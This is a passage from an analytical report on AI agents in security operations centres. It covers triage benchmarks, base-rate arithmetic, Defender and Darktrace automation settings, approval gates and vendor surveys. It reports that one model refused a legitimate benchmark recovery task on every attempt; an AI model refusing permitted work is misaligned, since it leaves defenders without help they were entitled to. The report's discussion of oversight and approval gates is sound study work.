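*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a more informative test from Amazon Web Services, counts the two kinds of mistake separately. The researchers took 129 patterns from the company's security response records, removed customers' details and replayed them as simulated incidents in controlled cloud environments. The attacks came from a separate account to imitate an outside intruder. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions, timings and techniques. Security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or contained too little evidence.

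The result was 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 benign activity that looked suspicious, such as administrators' legitimate work or files that a company had made public on purpose. Five engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled the cases. Each case had one labeller and one reviewer, who disagreed on about 8% of cases and settled them by discussion.

Amazon's own agent identified 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, averaged over 10 runs. It missed 14 attacks and called 85 benign cases malicious. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts identify 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. That range comes from operational data on analysts under time pressure, not from a test on the same cases, so the comparison at best suggests that the agent detects more attacks.

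The agent saw only CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which doesn't record what programs do inside a machine. It rejected 47.8% of the false alarms about malicious files, compared with 82.7% of those about misconfigured systems. A customer could reasonably let it close alerts about misconfigured systems but not those about malicious files.

The benchmark also measures whether an agent investigates or only repeats the alert. The engineers listed the facts that an investigation should turn up, and the agent reportedly found 41.9% of the ones not already in the alert. So it usually reached the right verdict with less than half of the evidence. That may be enough to decide whether to escalate, but an analyst who takes over the case can't assume that the agent's report is complete.

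Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Weighting the rejection rates for the four alert categories by number of cases gives about 69% overall, not 73.4%, so the published figure may be a few points too high. The 41.9% can't be an average, because it equals the figure for the best category and the other three are lower. The 97.1% detection rate matches its weighted average, so it looks like a fair report of what happened in the test.

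Tsegai and colleagues built another test, ALERT-BENCH, around the same choice between dismissing and escalating an alert. In some other benchmarks, they note, the agent receives the relevant evidence or answers a question about an attack. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent must retrieve its own evidence through the SIEM, which is much closer to a triage agent's actual work.

Threat hunting, the search for intruders that no rule has flagged, is harder than investigating an alert because the agent has less to start from. The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), tests this task. According to the updated text of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the agent receives raw Windows logs without hints and has to find when malicious events happened, and frontier models "fail badly". Newer models may do better.

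That result matters for closing alerts because a hunt is one of the few ways to find an attack after triage has closed its alert. Google's hunting agent has an easier task than the benchmark's, since it starts from a particular attacker, campaign or technique. Even so, a verdict of "Threat Not Found" doesn't confirm that the earlier closures were right.

### How the share of real attacks changes the result

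In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are attacks and 40% are false alarms, a share of false alarms that Begimher and colleagues regard as close to production conditions. For some kinds of alert, real attacks are far rarer. Microsoft says that in most organizations more than 90% of the emails that employees report are false positives.

Assume that a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and that 10 of them are real attacks. The 1% is an assumption for the example, not a measurement. At SIR-Bench's rates:

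- Of the 10 real attacks, the agent passes on 10 × 0.971 = 9.7 and closes 0.3.
- Of the 990 benign alerts, it closes 990 × 0.734 = 727 and passes on 263.

The same agent gives very different results if the share of real attacks changes:

| Real attacks per 1,000 alerts | Alerts closed | Real attacks among them | Alerts passed on | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 0.3 | 273 | 3.6% |
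| 100 | 664 | 2.9 | 336 | 28.9% |
| 500 | 382 | 14.5 | 618 | 78.5% |

If 10 of the 1,000 daily alerts are real attacks, the agent wrongly closes one of them every three or four days, or about one in every 2,500 alerts it closes. An analyst who catches 85 to 90% of attacks would miss 1 to 1.5 a day. Few SOCs could examine all 1,000 alerts by hand anyway. At the 30 minutes Google gives for a typical manual analysis, doing so would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

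That is still over 100 missed attacks a year. Many intrusions set off several alerts, which gives the agent more than one chance to catch them. If an attack caused three alerts and the agent's mistakes were independent, the agent would close all three about once in 40,000 attacks. The mistakes almost certainly aren't independent, because the same model may accept the same innocent explanation three times.

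Detection could also be worse outside the benchmark. Every benign case in SIR-Bench contains clear evidence that it is benign, and real attackers try to make their activity look benign. If detection fell to 90%, the agent would close the alert for one real attack a day.

Reviewing a random sample of closures won't catch many missed attacks. An analyst who rereads 5% of closures would read 36 a day and find a missed attack about once every ten weeks. That is too infrequent to estimate the error rate quickly or to stop most intruders. The analyst would do better to choose closures where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those involving administrator accounts, and closures where the agent stopped at its first assessment.

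### Closing on a verdict and acting on one

Fewer than 4% of the 273 alerts that the agent passes on are real, because benign alerts outnumber attacks 99 to 1 and the agent misjudges about a quarter of the benign ones. If analysts read those alerts, they lose time on the false ones but still have 727 fewer to read than before. If software isolated the machine behind each alert, it would cut off about 263 machines a day by mistake to contain fewer than ten attacks. For even half of the isolations to be right, the agent's false alarms would have to fall from 26.6% of benign alerts to about 1%.

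When attacks are rare, an agent's "benign" verdicts are almost always right and its "malicious" verdicts are usually wrong, even though the agent is better at recognizing attacks than false alarms. Evidence that an agent closes alerts well therefore doesn't show that it should act on the alerts it leaves open.

Google's example playbook requires high confidence before closing a false positive, but sets no confidence threshold for responding to a true positive with steps such as isolating the machine or blocking the user. The stricter check should be on the true-positive branch. Customers can add a condition there, and those whose alerts are mostly benign should do so.

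Microsoft's arrangement makes more sense given these numbers. The agent's required permissions let it read email and manage alerts, and a separate feature that uses its verdicts to propose remedies waits for an analyst's approval. Skipping that approval would make sense only for narrow classes of alert where false alarms are already very rare, such as a file that exactly matches known malware.

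## Isolating machines and disabling accounts without approval

Security software was containing attacks without approval before vendors sold AI agents to do it. In 2019 Darktrace, which sells software that detects unusual network activity, was already publishing accounts of attacks its product had contained in seconds. In August 2020 Microsoft made automatic malware removal the default for new customers of its endpoint product. By the time AI agents arrived, many organizations already let security software act without approval, sometimes without realizing it.

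### Microsoft's five settings for removing files

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is Microsoft's EDR software. Each alert starts an automated investigation on the affected machine, as israelcohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, explains on the company's blog. The software inspects files, running programs and other places where an attacker may have left evidence, and labels each item malicious, suspicious or clean. For each malicious item it prepares a remedy, such as removing a file. The customer's automation level determines whether that remedy runs immediately. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* defines five levels:

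| Automation level | What happens to a malicious file |
|---|---|
| No automated response | No investigation runs, so the software proposes nothing |
| Semi, all folders | Every removal waits for approval |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | The software clears temporary folders alone; other removals wait |
| Semi, core folders | Only removals from operating-system folders wait |
| Full | The software removes the file, and staff can undo it |

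The three middle levels use a file's location as a rough measure of how much damage an action on it could do. Deleting a file from a temporary folder seldom breaks anything, but deleting one from the Windows folder could stop the machine from working.

Originally, every removal required approval by default. Organizations that joined on or after August 16, 2020 got full automation by default, and on February 16, 2021 Microsoft began moving existing customers who had opted in to preview features to it. As of June 2024, older customers who had never sorted their devices into groups still had the approval setting, so a company's default could depend on when it signed up.

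israelcohen gives three reasons for the change: more accurate detection, a new undo function and better investigation software. Microsoft also reports that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers on lower levels. Part of that gap follows from the design, because a removal that nobody approves within seven days lapses, and Defender treats it as rejected. The figure also covers only files that Microsoft was confident were malware, so it can't show how often full automation removed a legitimate one.

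Darktrace gives customers a simpler choice between Human Confirmation mode, in which the software proposes an action and the security team approves it, and autonomous mode, in which the software acts at once. In a 2019 post, Darktrace called Human Confirmation a "starter mode" and described a customer using it who hadn't approved the software's actions in time to stop an attack.

As of May 2025, Darktrace still said that many organizations start with Human Confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks. The statement describes what customers do, not the default setting. Customers can also limit automatic action to certain times, devices or events. For example, a company could let the software act alone at night and require confirmation while analysts are at work.

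### Cutting off machines and accounts

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption works on a larger scale than file removal. It combines signals from laptops, email, accounts and applications into one incident, then identifies and contains the machines and accounts that the attacker controls. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) covered its extension to individual machines.

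Suppose an attacker has an accountant's password and starts encrypting shared files from the accountant's laptop. Microsoft documents several automatic responses that could apply:

- *Disable user* suspends the account, so the attacker can't use it for mail or anything else.
- *Contain user* leaves the account active but restricts what it can do on machines that run Defender, including signing in, opening files and connecting to other machines.
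- *Contain device* blocks communication with the laptop.
- *Isolate device* cuts the laptop off from the network except for the security services that staff need to investigate it.

Automatic isolation is the newest of the four. Microsoft put it into preview in May 2026 and was still limiting it to workstations in August. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, isolation lifts automatically after a set period, and staff can end it sooner.

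Attack disruption runs unless the customer opts out. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses. To opt out of all its automatic actions, a customer has to open a support case and briefly explain why.

A company that requires approval for every file removal can still have a whole machine cut off without approval. According to Microsoft's setup guide, attack disruption doesn't need manual approval on devices set to a semi level of automation. Microsoft's page on exclusions describes the strictest semi level as one where "All remediation actions require approval." The two pages agree only if containment doesn't count as remediation, a distinction that an administrator could easily miss.

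Only the "No automated response" setting exempts a device group from automatic isolation, and it also turns off automatic investigation on those devices. A hospital that used it to protect medical workstations from wrongful isolation would also lose the automatic checks that could alert staff to an infection.

A default setting can take effect without an organization deciding to use it. In *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, a question on Microsoft's user forum, an administrator asked why Defender had disabled an employee's account (redherring, 2025). The administrator agreed that Defender had correctly identified an attack in which a criminal intercepts the exchange between a user and a real sign-in page. But the organization had never seen Defender disable an account before, and the administrator couldn't find this behaviour in Microsoft's release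 notes.

Another user replied that it looked like attack disruption, which they believed had been generally available since 2023. Nobody at the organization seems to have decided to let software disable accounts. This administrator would probably have answered "no" if a survey had asked about automatic containment a week earlier.

### Choosing a response instead of following a rule

A playbook that isolates every machine contacting a listed address will isolate the payroll server as well as a receptionist's laptop, unless someone wrote an exception. Software that chooses its own response can adapt it to the case. If a laptop behaves suspiciously toward a file server, Darktrace's software may block only its connections to the file-sharing port. It can also restrict the laptop to its normal behaviour, or to that of similar machines, or cut off all its traffic. A narrower response disrupts less,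 so this choice can itself be a safety measure. As with an agent, though, nobody can approve the exact response in advance.

Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security-testing vendor Horizon3.ai, describe a wider shift of this kind, in which autonomous components in leading EDR products work alongside the rules that operators set and increasingly replace them. They study what happens when a customer's own AI agent configures such a product, using a lab test with Microsoft Defender as the defence and Horizon3.ai's automated tool as the attacker. The agent chooses the settings and Defender chooses the responses, so an analyst who approves the agent's new settings still hasn't approved the responses that Defender will later select.

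Microsoft has also extended attack disruption to targets that the attacker hasn't reached yet. This feature, predictive shielding, estimates where an attack will go next and turns on protections there. Microsoft says it blocks tactics such as restarting a machine in safe mode, which attackers do to tamper with the machine's defences. Microsoft also uses it against the abuse of stolen credentials, partly because responders can't simply switch off the servers and accounts that a business depends on.

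Requiring approval would be awkward for predictive shielding, since the analyst would have to judge a forecast before anything had happened on the machine. Weaker evidence is more acceptable here because temporarily blocking one tactic disrupts much less than isolating a machine that may be healthy.

None of this requires a language model to plan the response. Attack disruption uses small language models alongside decision trees, neural networks and other methods, and selects from responses Microsoft has built in. A language-model agent could go further by reading the change calendar, asking the laptop's owner a question and combining its tools into a response nobody listed beforehand.

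Microsoft is more cautious about such agents. In its white paper on the agentic SOC, it calls for human approval before an agent isolates an account, yet its attack disruption feature disables accounts without approval. The difference is defensible. Microsoft first runs its attack-disruption detectors in audit mode, then releases those that meet its quality requirements in stages. A detector that looks for one pattern can build a track record fairly quickly. An agent that investigates every case differently needs much longer, and an update to its underlying model may make its earlier record a poor guide.

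In other designs, a language model's judgment leads more directly to containment. For example, a customer's playbook can isolate a machine when Google's triage agent judges an alert to be a true positive.

Triage Warden, a smaller project, sorts actions into risk classes and offers four modes, according to its documentation, *Agentic AI Response*. In "assisted" mode the AI only makes suggestions. In "supervised" mode it carries out low-risk actions alone, and in "autonomous" mode it also carries out medium-risk and high-risk ones, except on protected targets. The most permissive mode, which also covers critical actions, is for emergencies and requires special authorization. Delay is most harmful in an emergency, but a wrong action also does the most damage then, and staff are least likely to have time to notice it.

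Customers can override the mode for a single action. An example in the documentation sets the default to supervised but sets machine isolation to assisted, so a person carries out the isolation.

| System | What it does alone | What waits for a person | How customers set limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender automated investigation | Removes malicious files at full automation | Some or all removals at the semi levels | Device group and folder | Microsoft |
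| Defender attack disruption | Contains users and devices, disables accounts, isolates workstations (preview) | Investigation, cleanup and bringing assets back online | Exempt accounts, device groups and addresses | Microsoft |
| Darktrace, autonomous mode | Anything from blocking one connection to quarantining a device | Whatever the customer places outside the limits | Time, device and event | Darktrace |
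| Triage Warden, supervised mode | Low-risk actions | Everything else | Risk class, protected targets, single actions | Triage Warden |

### Limits by confidence, asset, account and time

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment detectors at 99% or higher, based on production data, so at least 99 of every 100 containments should hit a real attack. Precision is the right measure here because it accounts for how rare attacks are. By the same measure, the triage agent in the previous section's example would have isolated the wrong machine more than 96% of the time. But Microsoft grades its own detectors, using machine-learning outputs, correlation between products and its own experts' classifications. The figure also covers Microsoft's customers as a whole, so a company with unusual administrative habits could see more mistakes.

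Microsoft adjusts both the evidence Defender needs before acting and the way it responds on important servers. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (DorFenigshtein, 2025) uses domain controllers, which check sign-ins for a whole organization, as its main example. Defender identifies these servers automatically, watches them with specialized detectors, and acts on weaker signals than it would elsewhere. Microsoft reasons that because these servers see little routine activity, an alert on them is more likely to be real. According to the post, this allowed Defender to intervene several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where the system was triggered.

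Defender requires less evidence to act on the machines where a mistake would do the most harm, which works only because its response there is also narrower. On a domain controller, it contains the compromised user and leaves the server running for everyone else. As of June 2026, it could also block a compromised critical server's address by methods meant to avoid disrupting work, but full automatic isolation remained limited to workstations.

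Privileged accounts have no comparable protection by default. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* suggests that customers might exempt sensitive accounts, which implies that attack disruption can disable an administrator's account until they do. Exemptions don't cover responses triggered by a customer's custom detection rules, so an exempt administrator can still lose access because of a rule that a colleague wrote. NVD's *CVE-2026-72665 Detail* (2026) reports an access-control flaw in Kibana, part of Elastic's security software, that let rule authors trigger responses, which raises the same question of who has authority to act.

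For account changes outside attack disruption, Microsoft told administrators in an August 2026 notice that an authorized analyst has to start the action.

A file removal awaiting approval lapses after seven days, and an automatic isolation lifts after its set period. If nobody responds, the file stays and the machine reconnects. This protects legitimate users from a forgotten mistake, but it helps the attacker when the threat is real.

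The following table lists the reversibility, blast radius and usual gate for six common actions. Revoking a session signs the user out until they sign in again. Among Microsoft's documented automatic actions, containing a user is the closest to this.

| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Usual gate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | Staff can undo it on one device or everywhere | Small in a temporary folder, larger in a system folder | None for new Defender customers since August 2020 | israelcohen; Microsoft |
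| Revoke a session (nearest equivalent: contain user) | Temporary, and staff can undo it | One user, on machines that run Defender | None in attack disruption | Microsoft |
| Isolate a laptop | Lifts automatically, or sooner if staff release it | One person's work | None in the preview when confidence is high | iTnews; Microsoft |
| Disable an administrator | Staff can undo it if another administrator can still sign in | Every system that depends on the account | None in attack disruption unless the customer exempts the account | Microsoft; Microsoft |
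| Isolate a production server | Staff can reconnect it, but they can't undo the outage | Everyone who uses the server | A person decides on full isolation; software may restrict users or addresses alone | Microsoft; DorFenigshtein |
| Change a firewall rule | Staff can remove the block | From one address to everyone behind the firewall | The customer chooses confirmation or autonomous mode | Darktrace |

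The usual approval requirements don't very closely match how much damage an action could do. Disabling an administrator's account can do far more damage than isolating a laptop, yet Microsoft's attack disruption can do either without approval. Reversibility probably explains more, since Microsoft's argument for acting first relies heavily on being able to undo the action. That argument is strong for files but weaker for accounts, because the person who would undo the action may be the one locked out.

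### When containment hits the wrong target

Even at 99% precision, up to one containment in 100 could hit a legitimate user or machine. Microsoft doesn't give the number of containments with the figure, so the number of people affected is unknown. The reply to redherring mentions some likely causes of mistaken containments, including software bugs, updates and penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack it. These specialists use real attack techniques, so a detector could correctly identify the behaviour and still lock out someone who had permission.

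The precision figure also comes from attackers who were mostly trying to avoid detection. An attacker who wants to shut a company down might trigger the defence on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026, reproduced by an unofficial feed) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable all user accounts. Isolating a device doesn't disable accounts, so the warning more likely concerns attack disruption as a whole. If the attack works in practice, confidence thresholds won't help much, because the attacker would be supplying the evidence needed to meet them.

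An attacker who could make every administrator's account look compromised would also lock out the people able to reverse the damage, so a company has good reason to keep at least one emergency administrator account, exempt it from automatic responses and store its credentials offline. Microsoft generally advises against exemptions because they leave gaps, but the gap seems worth accepting for a single account that nobody uses day to day, especially if any sign-in to it raises an alarm.

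Automated systems can also undo one another's work. Microsoft warns that some companies regularly run scripts to check that every current employee's account is enabled. During an attack, such a script could re-enable a compromised account that Defender had disabled. Both programs would be working as intended, and the analyst would see no obvious cause for the attacker's return.

### Leaving the recovery plan to an agent

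Containment gives defenders time, but someone still has to remove the attacker and decide when the machine is safe to reconnect. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents plan that work. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, built ten cloud computers and broke into each with a complete attack over the network. Their methods included a guessed password, a malicious software package and several published flaws. They then took a snapshot of each disk.

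Each agent received the disk copy and a security product's alerts and scan results, and was told to write reports and a recovery plan. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. The rest left traces such as altered files and settings, which an agent could find only by searching the disk. The agents carried out none of their plans, so the test measures whether they know what to do but not whether they would break anything while doing it.

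Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. Three language models graded each answer, giving up to three points for finding a problem and up to two for planning a fix. A human expert graded a sample without seeing the models' scores and gave very similar ones.

None of the 23 models completely detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, scoring 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning. Its average leaves out one of the hardest cases, a worm that spread through a software package, because the model refused that task on every attempt. An organization that relied on this agent would need a person ready to take over when it refused a task.

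Every model scored higher at finding problems than at planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, with 70.7% for finding problems and 36.0% for planning repairs. On a Windows server with a backdoor in its database, every model earned less than half of the planning points. The test covers models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

The agents averaged 75.4% at finding malicious programs, files and addresses, but only 58.8% at finding persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an attacker survive a restart or a cleanup. A conventional scanner scored 2.1% on persistence mechanisms.

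Wang and colleagues attribute the weak plans mostly to missing steps, since the steps the agents proposed were often correct. An agent would typically stop the malicious program and delete its file, but not replace the stolen passwords, block the attacker's outbound channel or check that the company's own service still worked.

Missing steps are a problem for any approval gate, which can only block harmful ones. An analyst who receives a plan to stop a program, delete a file and remove a scheduled task may find nothing wrong and approve all three actions, leaving in place a backdoor that the plan never mentions. The analyst would do better to compare the plan against a checklist drawn up before the incident.

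Written guidance also helps the agents themselves, though it may narrow what they look for. Wang and colleagues gave several models general instructions distilled from an incident-response team's working routines, without any answers to the test cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another machine, probably because it stopped searching once it had covered the categories in the instructions.

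These results support letting agents draft recovery plans and carry out the easily reversible steps, while a person decides when to reconnect the machine. Microsoft's automatic isolation complicates this because it expires on its own. If it expires while an analyst is still looking for a backdoor, the machine goes back on the network with anything the cleanup missed, and the analyst probably has to notice and isolate it again by hand.

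## What security teams let their agents do

Most evidence on which agent features customers turn on comes from surveys that vendors paid for. A few security teams have described their own agents, though some of those teams work for companies that sell the tools they describe.

### What about 100 teams told ViB

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. Kohgadai (2026), Prophet's director of product marketing, describes the respondents in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* as 250 security leaders and practitioners. The news site IT-Online (2026) calls them IT and cybersecurity professionals, which could include people who have never worked in a SOC.

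Forty percent of the 250 said they run AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had ruled it out. The teams already running AI gave these answers about what it may do:

| The most that the AI may do | Share of teams running AI |
|---|---|
| Triage alerts with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend an action, which a person then carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions | 30% |
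| Carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions | 13% |

No team gave AI full autonomy without supervision. Vectra AI summarizes the results as "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions", but this leaves out the teams in the last row. Counting them, 43% of the teams let AI carry out some actions. Kohgadai gives no examples of low-risk or medium-risk actions, so one team may have counted isolating a laptop as low-risk and another as medium-risk.

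Asked separately how they check the AI's work, 57% said a person must review every verdict before closure. Forty percent have senior analysts check a sample, 32% test the AI on labelled cases or simulated attacks, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures and 5% have no formal process. The answers add up to more than 100%, so teams could evidently give more than one.

Forty percent of 250 is 100, so the 13% in the last row of the table is about 13 teams. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

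1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of teams. For the 57%, that gives 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) = 0.097, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. For the 13% the margin is about 7 points, which allows anything from 6% to 20%. Even the zero for full autonomy fits a true share of up to about 3%.

The 100 teams almost certainly weren't a random sample. People who answer a survey about AI in the SOC are probably more interested in the subject than their peers, and the formula can't correct for that.

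Prophet also has an interest in some of the results because they help sell a commercial product. Its survey found that 72% of AI users had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and that 46% of teams that built their own tools had dropped or replaced them or never got them into production. The finding that most users still review every verdict is less useful for sales, which makes it a little easier to believe.

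This was Prophet's second annual survey, but Kohgadai gives no 2025 figures for review or autonomy. Future editions may not show a clear trend either, because with 100 teams each year, the share that reviews everything would have to move by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If it fell from 57% to 45% in 2027, vendors would probably announce a shift in trust, but the change would be too small for the survey to establish one.

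### Who answers, and what they count as AI

In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, gives no sample size with these figures.

Darktrace's 14% is far below Prophet's 43%, and Prophet's margin of error is too small to explain the gap. Different denominators may explain some of it, because Prophet's 43% covers only teams running AI. That is about 17% of everyone ViB surveyed, which is close to Darktrace's figure. The match may be a coincidence, though, since only 2% of Darktrace's respondents said that AI plays no role in decisions. The answer options also differ. A team that lets AI quarantine email but requires approval for everything else would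 fit Prophet's "low-risk" answer, but might choose Darktrace's middle level.

Answers also depend on the respondent's job. Among chief information security officers, 18% told Darktrace that AI acts independently and 5% that it only recommends. Among threat analysts, 9% said it acts independently and 27% that it only recommends. Darktrace suggests, perhaps rightly, that leaders overestimate how much advanced technology their organizations have deployed, while practitioners have a more realistic view. An earlier vendor survey found a similar split. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports that 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts saw productivity gains from AI in 2025.

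But analysts can be wrong too, like the administrator in the previous section who was surprised when Defender disabled an account. The surveys therefore measure what people believe they have permitted. They probably undercount automatic responses from older products, which respondents may not think of as AI.

In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said their security tools include agentic AI, but Darktrace concedes that some may misidentify the AI they use. 42% also reported generative adversarial networks. That share seems implausibly high for a specialized technique in which two models train against each other.

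Estimates of adoption vary even more widely. According to Vectra AI, Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, dated June 5, 2026, puts the market penetration of AI SOC Agents at 1 to 5% and calls the category embryonic. Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have built it into a defined SOC workflow. The survey covered 444 practitioners, and Horizon3.ai, a sponsor, distributes it.

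These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An analyst who pastes a strange command into ChatGPT counts toward the 79%, even if their employer hasn't bought an AI SOC Agent. Prophet's 40% falls somewhere in between because its respondents had to say that AI was running in their SOC. Gartner's narrow category is the most relevant to approval gates, and at 1 to 5% penetration, most organizations haven't had to decide what such an agent may do.

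### Questions that surveys asked twice

The SANS Institute runs two surveys that repeated some questions in 2025 and 2026. The earlier SOC figures come from *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). The broader security figures come from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which drew on 536 practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior leaders. The 2026 customization figure comes from an Infosecurity Magazine article, *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*.

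| Answer | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is part of a defined SOC workflow | 29.5% (apparently) | 36% | Crowley |
| The SOC uses AI outside any defined workflow | 39.8% | 43% (79% less 36%) | Crowley |
| The SOC uses vendors' AI tools without customizing them | 42% | 38% | Infosecurity Magazine |
| The organization actively uses AI in its security strategy | 50% | 78% | Bromiley |
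| AI has shown significant shortcomings in detection and response | 45% | 63% | Bromiley |
| The organization has a formal AI risk program | 35% | 36% | Bromiley |

The changes in the SOC survey are small. If about 440 people answered each year, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, so the growth in defined workflows is about the smallest change the survey could detect. The teams that don't customize their tools probably keep the vendor's default settings for which actions need human approval.

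The changes in the AI survey are much larger. Vectra AI treats it as the strongest evidence from outside the vendors, but the survey is only partly independent of them. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, the company behind the ViB survey, and the sponsor, Backslash, sells security software. The respondents also aren't typical of all organizations, since all of them confirmed that their organization was using AI or planning to.

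Far more organizations were using AI in 2026, so more people were in a position to see it fail. That could explain the rise in reported shortcomings from 45% to 63% without AI getting worse or users turning against it. If the question went to all respondents in both years, reported shortcomings grew by 40% while active use grew by 56%. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor whom Bromiley quotes, similarly attributes the rise to teams running AI at a scale where its faults become visible.

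Use of AI has clearly grown since 2025, but none of the repeated survey questions asks about authority to act, so we can't tell from these surveys whether users have changed which actions need human approval. The closest evidence is Bromiley's question about maturity, in which 7% of those using AI, or about 29 respondents, described their deployment as fully autonomous with very little oversight. That question covers all of cybersecurity, so the result doesn't contradict Prophet's finding that no SOC had granted full autonomy.

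### What named teams allow

Figma, the design software company, runs an agent that investigates security alerts. According to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security*, the agent reads the Slack discussion about an alert, searches past incidents and queries logs from more than 100 sources. It can also write a fix and open a pull request, which is a draft by default. According to the tl;dr sec newsletter issue *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*, Figma put its safety controls in the agent's tools rather than its instructions. This is stronger because an agent may misread an instruction but can't use a function that its tools don't have.

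Figma reports that its agents resolve complex alerts about 70% faster and have cut pages to on-call engineers by 20% by lowering the severity of some alerts. If an agent wrongly downgrades an alert at night, the on-call engineer may not be woken, and an intruder could go unnoticed until morning. Figma does not give the share of downgraded alerts that turned out to be real attacks. A team like Figma's could reasonably answer in Prophet's survey that its AI only recommends, since few people would think of changing a severity label as an action.

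When Figma built agents to review code, its engineers first worked on precision, the share of the agents' warnings that are correct. They labelled the false alarms from eight weeks of pull requests by hand and raised precision from 15% to 80%, according to another issue of tl;dr sec. A second pass then raised the share of known flaws that the agents caught by about 30%.

Vectra AI's main example of a retreat from autonomy is another engineering team, at a large online platform. The team wrote in the program of the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 that "we abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy in favor of LangGraph's bounded creativity model". LangGraph is a framework for laying out an agent's work as a set of steps with permitted routes between them. The team is almost certainly from Roblox, the games platform, because Cyware's *3 Black Hat USA 2026 Sessions Every Threat Intelligence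 Professional Should Attend* (2026) lists a talk on the same subject by the Roblox engineers Shoufu Luo and Zhenda Hu, with LangGraph workflows and human approval at every stage.

Vectra AI overstates the case when it calls this the strongest counterweight to vendors' claims that agents can handle a task from start to finish. The agents in the talk write detection rules and hunt for threats, and neither source describes them containing a threat. Fixed routes also differ from approval gates, which limit what happens to an agent's answer rather than how the agent reaches it. Cyware describes the underlying problem as inconsistent rules and invented logic, so the team probably changed course because agents without fixed routes were unreliable, rather than because one had done damage.

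Elastic's account has the most detail about a team coming to rely more on its agents. Musquez (2026), in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, reports that the company's agents were at first right about 60% of the time. They wrote long summaries for each case, and analysts stopped reading them because checking a wrong paragraph took longer than triaging the alert by hand. The team then kept the same model and gave the agents more context, including:

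- the instructions that engineers had written for the rule behind the alert;
- staff records showing, for example, whether an employee was new or about to leave;
- analysts' closing notes on the rule's cases from the past 30 days.

The AI's agreement with the analysts' closing verdicts rose to 92%. Elastic then added a button to its Slack alerts that closes a case as "AI Correct", assigns the case to the analyst who clicked it, and fills in the closing notes.

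The agents have formally gained no authority, because a person still closes every case, but the analyst now reads a summary and clicks a button instead of investigating. The 57% who review every verdict would presumably include both Elastic and a SOC where a senior analyst reopens the logs each time.

The button can also inflate Elastic's accuracy figure. Elastic calculates accuracy by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's, and the agents are instructed to treat the analyst's verdict as the truth. If an analyst hastily clicks to adopt the AI's verdict, the click counts as evidence that the AI was right and becomes a precedent for the next 30 days of cases. Elastic could avoid this by having analysts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdict. Like CrowdStrike's accuracy figure, the 92% doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and Elastic sells the software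 it is describing.

Other teams mostly use agents to produce work for people. Monte Carlo, a data-monitoring company, has 19 security agents that file a median of six tickets per business day and none on weekends, when nobody is there to read them. At Superhuman, which makes productivity software, one agent triages threat-intelligence alerts by itself. According to Superhuman's *New Threats Demand New Approaches*, another writes or adjusts detection rules but submits them as pull requests. Of Superhuman's agents, only the one that simulates attacks can reach the open internet, and it runs only when a person starts it.

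OpenAI may go further. tl;dr sec summarizes a post in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, describes using AI for continuous alert triage and automated response, but the summary doesn't list the actions involved. These accounts come from software companies whose engineers can build and supervise agents, and teams seldom write about failed projects. Organizations without those engineers, such as a hospital with three analysts, may have very different experiences.

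### Why users permit less than vendors advertise

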